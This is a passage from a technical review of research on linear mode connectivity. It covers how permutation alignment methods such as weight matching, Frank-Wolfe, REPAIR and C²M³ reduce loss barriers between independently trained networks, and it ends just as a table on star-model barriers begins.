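| Sinkhorn, midpoint loss | Yes | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Sinkhorn, random-point loss | Yes | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The CIFAR-10 results can be compared directly because every method was given the same pairs of networks. Most of the barrier that remained after weight matching could be removed, so stopping the search there would have made the networks look less connected than they are. Some of the improvement came from optimizing the weight distance better (0.27 to 0.19), but the largest came from a better search on the loss.

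Optimizing only the midpoint can produce a line along which the loss dips in the middle and rises to a hump on either side. Guerrero Peña and colleagues saw this with both their own method and the straight-through estimator. On a small regression task, fitting a cubic curve, the average barrier was 0.17 with the midpoint objective and 0.03 with the random-point objective.

Their method had less success on deeper networks. With the weight-distance objective, it connected two VGG11s trained on CIFAR-10, but neither their method nor weight matching connected two VGG19s. Their implementation also couldn't handle skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past one or more layers. Skip connections define ResNets, so the method wasn't tested on the networks for which width seems to matter most.

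In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) reports a search that keeps the weight-matching objective but uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to update all the layers together. Each step computes how the score would change with each layer's permutation and solves an assignment problem for every layer to find the most promising direction. It then moves all the permutations part of the way in that direction, by the amount that raises the score most. The intermediate matrices are again soft, so the search can delay settling on a permutation for one layer until the others have adjusted.

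This removes one source of randomness. Weight matching goes through the layers in random order, and the order affects the result. For one pair of networks, nine runs gave averaged networks with training accuracies between 62% and 71%, while Frank-Wolfe always gave 68%. A single run of weight matching can therefore overstate the barrier by a fair amount. Running it several times and keeping the best result improves the estimate and takes little compute.

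The most recent of these methods comes from Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*. It also delays firm choices, but without gradient descent. For each layer, from input to output, it computes the same similarity matrix $C$ as weight matching and finds the best assignment $\hat P$. Instead of adopting $\hat P$ at once, it uses

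$$P = \hat P\Big[\tau\,(\hat P^\top C)^{\langle\tau\rangle} + (1-\tau) I\Big],$$

where $\langle\tau\rangle$ means raising the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) to the power $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ this is just the similarity matrix $C$, and at $\tau = 0$ it is the permutation $\hat P$. The method uses $\tau = 1$, then 0.5, then 0, and finishes with ordinary weight matching.

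Horioka and colleagues tested it on neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that store a three-dimensional scene and can draw it from any angle. For each of eight scenes, they trained two NeRFs from different random starts, aligned them, and compared the averaged network's images with the true images. They measured the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better.

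| Alignment | PSNR at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Straight-through estimator | 11.8 |
| Progressive alignment | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

The new method clearly beat weight matching, but the images were still blurred, so it reduced the barrier without removing it. The improvement also depended on the schedule. Leaving out the step at $\tau=0.5$ lowered the result to 12.9, and adding two more steps lowered it to 13.5. Plain activation matching did better than all of these. Horioka and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because activation matching needs data. That objection is reasonable for someone choosing a practical tool, but it doesn't matter for the conjecture, which only requires that a working permutation exist.

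They explain the improvement by saying that weight matching commits too early and gets stuck. Their small example doesn't support this very well. It uses two three-layer networks with three neurons per layer, and they declare the original order correct. Weight matching reverses the second layer, which raises that layer's score from −26 to 37. The order they call correct therefore scores much worse on the objective that weight matching is meant to maximize. If the original order really is the right one, the objective is wrong, and a better optimizer would miss the right order too.

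The NeRF experiments also cast doubt on the usual check of a search method, which is whether it can undo a known shuffle. Horioka and colleagues tested OT4P, an older gradient-based method, which put about 99% of the neurons back in place when the second NeRF was a shuffled copy of the first. On independently trained NeRFs, it did no better than no alignment, with a PSNR of 6.1 at the same setting. Weight matching undid the shuffle perfectly but fell well short of activation matching on independent networks. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that a search would find a good permutation between networks that merely resemble each other, although a search that fails it is unreliable.

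### Whether better search lowers the width needed

Barriers in narrow networks could mean that the conjecture's width threshold is high, or that the search is missing good permutations. If the search is missing them, a better one should connect narrower networks. Crisostomi makes the most direct comparison, using pairs of ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with layer normalization. The table shows the average barriers in test loss.

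| Width multiplier | No alignment | Weight matching | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.45 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 4× | 3.26 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 8× | 2.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 16× | 2.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Weight matching and Frank-Wolfe leave indistinguishable barriers at all four widths, including a large one at 4× and a small one at 8×. If weight matching were failing in narrow networks because it updates one layer at a time, Frank-Wolfe should have done better, since it updates all the layers together, but it didn't. Frank-Wolfe isn't guaranteed to find the best permutation either, so both methods could be missing it, but if so, it would be odd for them to leave the same barrier at every width.

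On harder problems, Frank-Wolfe did a little better than weight matching. For 8× ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, it left a test barrier of 1.42, compared with 1.54 for weight matching. For 2× ResNets with batch normalization trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 3.79 with Frank-Wolfe and 4.62 with weight matching. Neither method came close to removing the barrier in either case, and switching from layer to batch normalization made far more difference than switching search methods.

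The objective could still be wrong. Both methods try to bring the weights close together, but Ito and colleagues found that even when weight matching removes the barrier, it shortens the distance between the networks by no more than 20%. They argue that weight matching works by lining up the directions in each layer's weights that have the largest singular values, and therefore the most effect on the output. The straight-through estimator can also connect networks, but the permutations it found didn't line up these directions. So more than one kind of permutation can probably remove a barrier, and a search for close weights would find only one kind.

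Guerrero Peña and colleagues also found that, in MLPs of the same width, training the permutation on the loss left a CIFAR-10 barrier about a fifth as large as weight matching did. The smallest width at which weight matching succeeds is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest width at which the conjecture holds, and for MLPs the true threshold is probably lower. No comparable result exists for ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues found only a modest advantage for the straight-through estimator, and none of these searches connected ResNets of standard width.

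Ainsworth and colleagues suggested another possible explanation, that the layers of two trained networks may be related by a more general linear map than a permutation, in which one neuron in A corresponds to a mixture of several neurons in B. A wide network might have enough neurons for a one-to-one matching to exist anyway, while a narrow one would not. In that case, no search over permutations could remove the barrier between narrow networks. The obvious test is to train permutations on the loss at random points of the line, as Guerrero Peña and colleagues did, for ResNets of increasing width. If the barrier vanished at a much smaller width than 32×, the earlier failures would have been mostly due to the search method.

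## What happens inside the averaged network

Averaging two well-aligned networks can still produce a much less accurate one. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation matching, pairing the neurons of two ResNet18 networks by how strongly their responses correlated. Each network classified about 95.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the averaged network classified only 66.0% correctly. Most of this drop in accuracy came from a side effect of averaging, which the researchers could undo without changing the permutation.

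### Averaging weakens the signal

Take a neuron in the first hidden layer of network A and its partner in network B. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be their values before the ReLU, which vary from image to image. Both neurons see the same image, so the averaged neuron computes exactly $(X_A+X_B)/2$. If the two values have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{X_A+X_B}{2}\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

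Averaging two uncorrelated neurons halves their variance, and the loss shrinks to zero as their correlation approaches 1. Jordan and colleagues found that aligned neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them keeps about 70% of the variance.

If every layer kept 70% of the variance that reached it, about 3% would remain after 10 layers and less than 0.1% after 20. The actual loss can be measured by adding up the variances of all the neurons in a layer of the averaged network and dividing by the same total in the original networks. In a 35-layer MLP trained on MNIST, this ratio fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it fell by more than a factor of ten. This is called variance collapse. The last layers then respond almost identically to every image, which would explain why barriers between aligned networks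 grow with depth.

The 70% calculation is exact only for the first layer. Deeper in the averaged network, each layer applies averaged weights to averaged features. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the features that enter a layer in the two networks, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ that layer's weights. Leaving out the biases, the averaged layer computes

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2} = \frac14\big(W_Ah_A + W_Bh_B + W_Ah_B + W_Bh_A\big).$$

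The last two terms apply each network's weights to the other network's features. If their sum equals that of the first two, the result is the average of the two networks' outputs. The variance is then lower than in the original networks, but this reduction doesn't compound from layer to layer. If the last two terms are zero, the result is only half that average, and each further layer halves it again. This is close to what happens in very wide networks without alignment, where Ito and colleagues describe each layer's output as a sum of the two networks' outputs that shrinks exponentially with depth.

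Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, measured how much each layer adds to the shrinkage. They used unaligned ResNet-20 networks trained by a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and they averaged the means. They defined a layer's gain as the squared size of its output, before normalization, divided by the squared size of its input. The gain falls by a factor of

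$$Q = \frac{2}{1+\eta}\,\Gamma,$$

where $\eta$ measures how similar the two networks' outputs are when both receive the averaged features. The factor $2/(1+\eta)$ is the formula of Jordan and colleagues turned upside down. The factor $\Gamma$ is how much less the original weights amplify the averaged features than their own. In the first layer $\Gamma$ is 1, because every network receives the same image.

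In the hidden layers, $\eta$ was close to zero at every width, so averaging the outputs roughly halved the gain. The median $\Gamma$ was 1.44 at standard width and about 1.9 at 16 and 32 times that width. Each hidden layer in the wide networks therefore lost nearly three quarters of its gain, a reduction by a factor of nearly four. Averaging the outputs accounted for a factor of about two, and weights acting on features that didn't suit them accounted for the rest. Alignment should reduce both losses, since it makes the outputs more similar and the features more compatible, but these measurements don't include aligned networks.

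### Why a weak signal hurts

Shrinkage alone needn't lower accuracy, since scaling down the layers' outputs doesn't change the top prediction of a ReLU network without biases, but it can when there are biases. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, split each layer's response into $f(x)-f(0)$, which depends on the image, and $f(0)$, the response to an input of all zeros. Suppose averaging multiplies every layer's weights by a factor $\lambda<1$. After $\ell$ layers, the part that depends on the image has been multiplied by $\lambda^\ell$. A bias added at layer $j$ passes through only the later layers, so its contribution is multiplied by only $\lambda^{\ell-j}$. Towards the end of the network, recent biases can therefore outweigh the part that depends on the image.

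Qu and Horvath averaged two eight-layer linear networks trained on MNIST and found that the part of the signal that depended on the image faded towards zero with depth, while the constant part grew and eventually overtook it. They found similar fading in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding skip connections to the linear networks generally improved the averaged network, presumably because these connections carry the early, less damaged signal past later layers.

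### Restoring the variance

REPAIR corrects the averaged network one neuron at a time. It rescales and shifts each neuron's value $X_\alpha$, before the ReLU, so that its mean and standard deviation match a blend of the original ones:

$$\mathbb E[X_\alpha] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[X_A]+\alpha\,\mathbb E[X_B],\qquad \operatorname{std}(X_\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\operatorname{std}(X_A)+\alpha\operatorname{std}(X_B).$$

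A quick version computes the rescaling from the original networks alone, using the variance formula above, which is exact for the first layer and approximate afterwards. With this correction, averaged MLPs of up to 27 layers exceeded 90% accuracy on MNIST, compared with six layers without it. For harder cases, Jordan and colleagues insert batch normalization after each layer they correct. They run about 5,000 training images through the averaged network to measure its actual means and variances, then freeze the correction. For ResNets, they also correct the output of each residual block, the group of layers that a skip connection spans.

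The table gives test accuracy at the midpoint between aligned networks.

| Network | Data | Normalization | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Batch | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width | CIFAR-10 | Batch | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width | CIFAR-10 | Layer | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | Batch | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Batch | below 1% | 56.5% |
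| ResNet50, 2× width | ImageNet | Batch | below 1% | 64.2% |

On CIFAR-10, REPAIR nearly removed the barrier, leaving about 1.5 percentage points for ResNet18. On ImageNet, it left 20.1 points for ResNet50 and 12.9 for the double-width version. The wider network still had a lower barrier after the correction, so variance collapse doesn't fully explain the barriers in narrow networks. REPAIR also lowered the barrier for ResNet-20 networks without normalization.

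Layer normalization greatly reduced the barrier even before any correction. It rescales each layer's response afresh for every image, so a weakened response in one layer doesn't carry over to the next, as it does with the stored averages of batch normalization. Jordan and colleagues use this to explain why Singh and Jaggi still found a 16-point barrier after aligning ordinary ResNet18s, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported a zero barrier for very wide ResNets using methods that were no more flexible. Ainsworth and colleagues had switched to layer normalization. The explanation is convincing, and it implies that some barriers in the early literature came from stale statistics rather than bad permutations.

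REPAIR doesn't always help. When Qu and Horvath averaged two VGG16 networks after activation matching, the averaged network had 46.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. REPAIR lowered this to 39.1%, but rescaling the neurons without shifting their means raised it to 84.7%, compared with almost 92% for the original networks. Qu and Horvath suggest that restoring the means puts back a constant offset that outweighs the weak signal. Multiplying the biases at layer $\ell$ by $(1/2)^\ell$, so that they shrink in step with the weights, worked almost as well as rescaling (82.9%). REPAIR remained the best method for networks with skip connections and for ImageNet. Jordan and colleagues had also found small barriers after REPAIR for VGGs of 11 to 19 layers, so its failure on VGG16 probably depends on details of the networks or their training.

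### Whether a corrected network is still on the line

The conjecture concerns the loss at points $\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$ on the straight line between the two networks' weights. Folding REPAIR's correction into the averaged network's weights and biases keeps the original architecture but moves the weights off that line. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling takes them outside "strictly permuted linear interpolation", though they count their results as support for the conjecture.

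For networks with batch normalization, there is a good argument that recomputing only the stored averages keeps the network on the line. SGD doesn't train these averages. They measure how a network with given weights responds to data, so they need to be measured again when the weights change. Recomputing them for the averaged ResNet50 gave 53.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Correcting the outputs of the residual blocks added another 3.3 points, but that correction leaves the line, as does any correction to a network without batch normalization.

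REPAIR moves the averaged network off the line between the two trained networks, but its success still supports the idea that aligned networks have compatible features. It sets only two numbers per neuron, while a neuron in a wide convolutional layer can have thousands of incoming weights. A correction that small couldn't produce 94% accuracy unless the averaged weights already contained most of what the network needed. This doesn't establish that the loss between the aligned networks is low, because the strict definition uses the barriers measured before correction.

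### Averaged weights and averaged features

When networks do connect, their inner layers combine in an orderly way. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* calls this layerwise linear feature connectivity. For every layer $\ell$ and every position $\alpha$ on the line, there is a positive number $c$ such that

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B),$$

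where $f^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's output after the ReLU. So the features of the averaged network point in the same direction as the average of the two networks' features. The factor $c$ allows for some shrinkage, but in most cases it was close to 1, so the collapse described above was largely absent.

Applied to the last layer, this property limits the averaged network's error. If both original networks give the correct class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. The averaged network can therefore be wrong only where at least one of the originals is wrong. If each original has an error of at most $\epsilon$, every network on the line between them has an error of at most $2\epsilon$. The bound is loose, since it allows a network on the line to have 10% error when both originals have 5%.

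Zhou and colleagues tested the property by comparing the averaged network's features with the average of the original networks' features, image by image. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers, both for networks that had shared their early training and for independently trained networks after alignment. The two original networks' features were clearly less similar to each other, so the match didn't occur just because the networks had the same features. Pairs of networks that weren't connected didn't have the property.

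Weak additivity and commutativity, the two conditions introduced with the theorems for wide networks, together guarantee this property. Weak additivity, under which ReLU preserves blends, holds whenever the two values have the same sign. If they are 1 and $-1$, the midpoint gives $\mathrm{relu}(0)=0$, while the average of the two outputs is 0.5. Aligned neurons therefore don't have to respond equally strongly, but they should mostly switch on for the same images. Commutativity, which makes the cross terms in a layer add up to the same thing as the other two, can also be written as

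$$(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)=0.$$

Weight matching reduces the difference between the two networks' weights, and activation matching reduces the difference between their features. Zhou and colleagues interpret both methods as ways to achieve commutativity. In the connected networks they studied, however, both differences were substantial, yet their product was close to zero. The features must therefore differ mainly in directions that the difference in weights maps to nearly zero.

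### Aligned directions instead of close weights

In their analysis of weight matching, Ito and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They first checked whether weight matching works by bringing the networks close together. If it did, the barrier between them should be predictable from the slope and curvature of the loss at each endpoint. The table compares that prediction with the barrier they measured at the midpoint. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

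| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| MLP, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

A 7% reduction in distance is small. If the two weight vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, their cosine similarity after alignment is only about 0.13. The predictions for the CIFAR-10 networks are also far too high, so the networks are too far apart for the local shape of the loss to explain why they connect.

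The explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weights as

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

The layer multiplies the component of its input along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $s_i$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. Reordering neurons changes the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$, but not the singular values. Ito and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds and found that their hidden layers had almost the same singular values. The networks therefore differ mostly in the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$.

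They then showed that minimizing the distance between two networks is the same as maximizing, over all layers,

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i^A s_j^B\,\big(u_i^A\cdot P_\ell u_j^B\big)\big(v_i^A\cdot P_{\ell-1}v_j^B\big).$$

In weight matching, each pair of directions counts in proportion to the product of its singular values. Aligning two directions with singular values of 10 therefore contributes a hundred times as much as aligning two with singular values of 1. As a result, weight matching mainly aligns the few directions that a layer amplifies most. It can leave the rest unaligned, and these keep the total distance large.

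Agreement on those few directions helps only if they matter for the output. Ito and colleagues measured how much of a hidden layer's input lay along each $v_i$ and found it concentrated on the directions with large singular values. Two layers that agree on these directions will produce similar outputs for typical inputs, even if most of their weights differ. This would also make the product in the commutativity condition small, even if neither bracket is small.

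The direct measurements of alignment are less striking. The alignment score is 1 for perfectly aligned directions and was almost zero for unaligned networks. Weight matching raised the score, and raised it more among directions whose singular value was above 30% of the layer's largest. Even then, the score reached only about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet-20. For the MLPs, the averaged network's dominant directions matched those of the original networks much better, with scores above 0.8. The account seems well supported for MLPs and plausible, though less complete, for deeper networks.

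Activation matching gave similar results, but permutations trained directly on the loss did not. For ResNet-20, these permutations left a barrier of 0.12, slightly lower than with weight matching, but their alignment score was 0.01 and they did not reduce the distance between the networks. Nobody has given an equally detailed explanation of how these permutations connect networks.

### A small gain near the endpoints

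The barrier describes only the worst point on the line between two networks, and points near an end can be more accurate than the network at that end. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, then aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching. At 16 times the standard width, moving 10% of the way from one network towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. They chose the 10% using training data, so the gain doesn't come from picking the best point on the test set. It was smaller at lower widths (0.12 points at 8× and 0.05 at 4×) and at 32×. Accuracy fell again towards the midpoint.

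A gain this small could come simply from disturbing the network's weights. Slight disturbances sometimes act as regularization, meaning that they make the network rely less on accidents of its training data. To check for this, the researchers repeated the step in other directions.

| Direction of the step, 16× width | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Towards the aligned partner | +0.181 |
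| Towards an unaligned partner | −0.073 |
| Towards a random point at the same distance | −0.002 |
| Towards the aligned partner, with a random half of the weight changes reversed | −0.077 |

They also added noise to the original network's class scores to imitate the difference between the two sets of scores. This lowered accuracy slightly. The unaligned partner is probably the best of these controls, because a step towards it also mixes in trained weights and shrinks the original ones by about the same amount. Simple regularization therefore can't explain the gain.

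The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100, where aligned pairs gained 0.32 points and unaligned pairs gained nothing. It was much weaker for Tiny-10, a small convolutional network without skip connections. At 16× width, aligned Tiny-10 pairs gained 0.054 points and unaligned pairs gained 0.050. At 8×, the unaligned pairs gained more. The role of alignment is well established for these wide ResNets, but not for networks in general.

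Kiss and colleagues also tested whether the network near A picks up answers from the partner network, B. On average, it corrected about 60 of A's mistakes on the 10,000 test images and made about 40 new ones. Of the corrected answers, an average of 40.7 matched B's top prediction, but 39.3 matched that of an unrelated network, C. So the step towards B doesn't seem to transfer B's particular predictions. The researchers suggest that it acts as an "informed" form of regularization that sharpens A's own decisions. The accuracy gain was larger for less accurate networks. It was 0.73 points after 60 of the 250 rounds of training and about 1.5 points when 95% of the weights were removed.

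A and B are still different solutions after alignment. If B had become an exact copy of A, moving from A towards B in weight space would have changed nothing, so there could have been no gain. The correlation between matched neurons is also only 0.4, and the networks make different mistakes, since averaging their class scores raised accuracy from about 95.0% to 95.8%. Yet the ResNets gained only when their neurons were in matching order, so their weights must have something in common that alignment brings out. This is compatible with the conjecture, which requires aligned solutions to share a low-loss region but not to be identical.

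## Aligning three or more networks at once

Low barriers between pairs of networks fit the idea of one shared region, but they would also appear if each pair shared a different region. To help distinguish these cases, one can reorder networks A and B so that each has a low barrier with a third network, C, and then measure the barrier between the reordered A and B. If all three lie in a single convex low-loss region, that barrier should be close to zero.

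Sharma and colleagues point out that the common phrase "in the same basin" implies that if networks A and B each share a basin with C, they also share one with each other. Weak connectivity doesn't guarantee this, because the reordering that connects A to B may break A's connection to C.

### One permutation for many related networks

Sharma and colleagues began with an easier case, in which one permutation has to work for many networks from the same two training runs. They trained two VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10, aligned the finished networks by weight or activation matching, and applied the same permutation to earlier checkpoints. The error barrier was between 3% and 8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks before alignment. ResNet-20 and other image datasets gave similar results.

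The permutation also worked for networks that were not used to compute it. The researchers copied each run partway through training and finished the copies separately, as Frankle and colleagues had done. When they made the copies after about five or more passes through the data, the permutation for the two original runs also connected a copy of one run to a copy of the other. It therefore seems to match whole neighbourhoods of solutions, though the copies shared much of their training with the originals.

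The researchers then pruned both networks in rounds. Each round removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained them. The permutation computed from the two full networks connected the pruned ones better than a permutation computed from the pruned networks themselves, so weight matching had missed a better permutation of the pruned networks.

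They also transferred the pruning mask, which specifies the weights to keep. After reordering B to match A, they applied A's mask to B and retrained the remaining weights. B matched the full network's accuracy through 12 rounds of pruning, which left only about 7% of the weights. Without the reordering, A's mask failed at every level of pruning. This is good evidence that matched neurons have similar roles in the two networks, which a low barrier alone doesn't establish.

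All these networks come from two runs, so the results support simultaneous weak connectivity and leave strong connectivity open.

### The three-network test

To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues independently trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. They compared this indirect alignment with aligning A and B directly, for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of increasing width.

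The indirect barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than the direct one. The two procedures also produced different permutations, which didn't become more alike as width increased. Sharma and colleagues saw the falling barrier as the first evidence for strong connectivity, and conjectured that sufficiently wide networks have it. They suggested that the matching algorithms may cause the remaining gap. This is plausible because several permutations may connect A to C while only some of them also connect A to B, and the procedure doesn't favour those.

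Indirect alignment also does worse for a simple geometric reason. Matching A to C partly fits A to accidents of C's training run that B doesn't share. If A and B each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with C after alignment, and the rest of A is unrelated to the rest of B, the similarity between A and B is only $c^2$. With $c = 0.13$, roughly the value for the aligned CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section, $c^2$ is less than 0.02.

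Barriers fall with width even without alignment, which weakens the evidence from the indirect barrier's fall. In the ResNet-20 pairs that Crisostomi measured, the unaligned loss barrier more than halved between 2× and 16× width. The indirect barrier could therefore shrink even if aligning A and B to C did nothing to align them with each other. Measuring the share of the unaligned barrier that indirect alignment removes at each width would be more informative.

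The choice of search method matters more with three networks than with two. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching can do better than the straight-through estimator when merging three or more networks, although the estimator is at least as good for pairs. This fits their view that weight matching aligns each layer's dominant directions. If the dominant directions of networks A and B both align with those of network C, they also align with each other. The estimator trains a permutation only to lower the loss between A and C, which doesn't ensure that A also aligns with B.

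### Methods that align all the networks together

Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) showed in *C²M³* that permutations found for pairs of networks can be inconsistent with one another. They used weight matching to find permutations from network A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, then applied all three to A in turn. Consistent permutations would have returned every neuron to its original place, but these produced a reordered copy of A at a distance of 41 from the original in weight space, with a loss barrier between the two.

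Their method gives each network a single permutation to a common ordering, which they call the universe. Reordering B to match A then means moving B to the universe and from there to A's ordering:

$$P^{AB} = P^A (P^B)^\top.$$

Composing the permutations around any cycle now gives the identity, since each $P^\top P$ is the identity. Strong connectivity requires this consistency, but here it holds by construction, even for random permutations. Evidence for a shared region therefore has to come from the loss of the averaged networks.

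The method chooses the permutations that make all pairs of networks as similar as possible. Writing $\tilde\theta_p$ for network $p$ in the universe, it maximizes

$$\sum_{p\neq q} \tilde\theta_p\cdot\tilde\theta_q \;=\; \Big\lVert \sum_p \tilde\theta_p \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_p \lVert\theta_p\rVert^2.$$

Reordering doesn't change the last term, so the method in effect makes the averaged weights as large as possible. Averaging tends to shrink weights when the networks' neurons don't match, and the method counters this.

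Ainsworth and colleagues had already proposed MergeMany, a procedure for aligning several networks. It repeatedly leaves out one network, averages the others, and aligns the one left out to that average. Each step is meant to increase the same sum. The newer method differs mainly in its search, using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to update all the permutations at once. Crisostomi and colleagues compared the two by merging five independently trained networks. The table gives the test accuracy of the averaged network. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and REPAIR is the correction that restores each neuron's mean and variance.

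| Network and data | No alignment | MergeMany | MergeMany, REPAIR | C²M³ | C²M³, REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, EMNIST | 3% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| ResNet, EMNIST | 4% | 3% | 3% | 27% | 60% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 50% | 40% | 69% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 57% | 11% | 62% |

The newer method did better in every row, but the averaged ResNets and VGGs were still poor classifiers. For comparison, a single ResNet-20 gets over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Except for the ResNets on EMNIST, the two methods were close before REPAIR, so much of the newer method's advantage comes from how well REPAIR works afterwards. Crisostomi and colleagues suggest that REPAIR has to take its target statistics from meaningful endpoints, and that the networks in the universe provide them.

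The researchers merged three ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the standard width. The merged network's accuracy rose steeply with width, and at 16× the loss barrier was gone. This is stronger support for a convex region than three low barriers between pairs would be, since low loss along the sides of a triangle doesn't guarantee low loss in the middle.

Adding networks did little harm in the cases they tried. Averages of up to 20 MLPs stayed above 98% accuracy. For ResNet-20s at 4× width, accuracy went up and down as the number of networks grew, which suggests that it depends more on which networks are averaged than on how many. When they aligned five of these ResNets to one of the five instead of to the universe, accuracy varied widely with the choice of reference and fell as low as 65%. Aligning to the universe did about as well as aligning to the best reference.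 A three-network test that uses a single C could therefore give an unusually good or bad result by chance.

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, confirmed that search methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one convex low-loss region. They then extended the straight-through estimator, which trains the permutations on the loss, to several networks at once. The average of the reordered networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs of them were also small. As they added networks, the loss surface around the average became flatter, as measured by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvature in all directions).

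This is the most direct evidence so far for strong connectivity, because all the pairs connect using one permutation per network. It also weakens the case that the shape of the landscape caused earlier failures, since a search designed for the task succeeded where pairwise methods had failed. But the search used the whole set of networks to choose each permutation. Under strong connectivity, a network's permutation depends on that network alone, so it should keep working when new networks are added. One could test this by fixing the existing permutations, aligning one new network to the average of the aligned networks, and measuring the barriers between it and each of the others.

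### Random mixtures of aligned networks

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, applied a broader test of convexity to independently trained networks. They mixed five ResNet-20s using random weights that sum to 1, then compared the mixed network's accuracy with the same weighted average of the five accuracies. They tried weight matching to one reference network and a joint version that aligns each network to all the others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points (Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet).

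| Data | No alignment | Aligned to one reference | Aligned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

Joint alignment helped on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on the harder tasks, and the networks never ended up in one low-loss region. Lion and colleagues concluded that permutations can't bring an ordinary set of separate runs into a single basin, but this goes further than their evidence. They tried only one kind of search, based on weights. Ito and colleagues later succeeded with a search based on the loss, which is a reason to doubt that such failures are final. The result still counts against the convenient version of the conjecture, in which an alignment that takes little compute makes ordinary networks safe to average.

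### A star-shaped region

For narrower networks, Sonthalia and colleagues proposed that the solutions form a star domain, in which one central solution connects to all the others. A starfish has this shape because a straight line from its centre to the tip of any arm stays inside the body, while a line between two tips may leave it. Every convex region is a star domain in which any point can be the centre.

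If $h$ is the width above which solutions form a convex region after reordering, the star domain conjecture is that they form a star domain above a smaller width $\alpha h$, with $0 < \alpha < 1$. The star model is the solution at the center of this domain. A star domain requires more than a path with one corner between each pair of solutions, because every pair must share the same corner, the star model.

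They search for a star model by training one. Given $N$ finished networks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, called source models, their Starlight method looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss along all the lines to them:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \int_0^1 L\big((1-t)\,\theta + t\,\pi_n[\theta_n]\big)\,dt.$$

At the start of each pass through the data, weight matching aligns every source model to the current $\theta$. Each training step then picks a random source model and a random point on the line between $\theta$ and that model, computes the loss there on a batch of examples, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. The source models change only in the order of their neurons.

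With 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the barriers between the star model and its source models were essentially zero. This alone is weak evidence of a shared region, because the star model was trained to have low loss along the lines to those source models. Sonthalia and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lin, Li and Wu, who found networks connected to a finite set of VGG16 solutions without using permutations. A large network evidently has enough freedom to connect to a chosen set of solutions.

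The informative test uses networks that played no part in training the star model. The table compares the barriers between these networks and the star model with the barriers between pairs of ordinary networks. All barriers are measured in training loss after weight matching.

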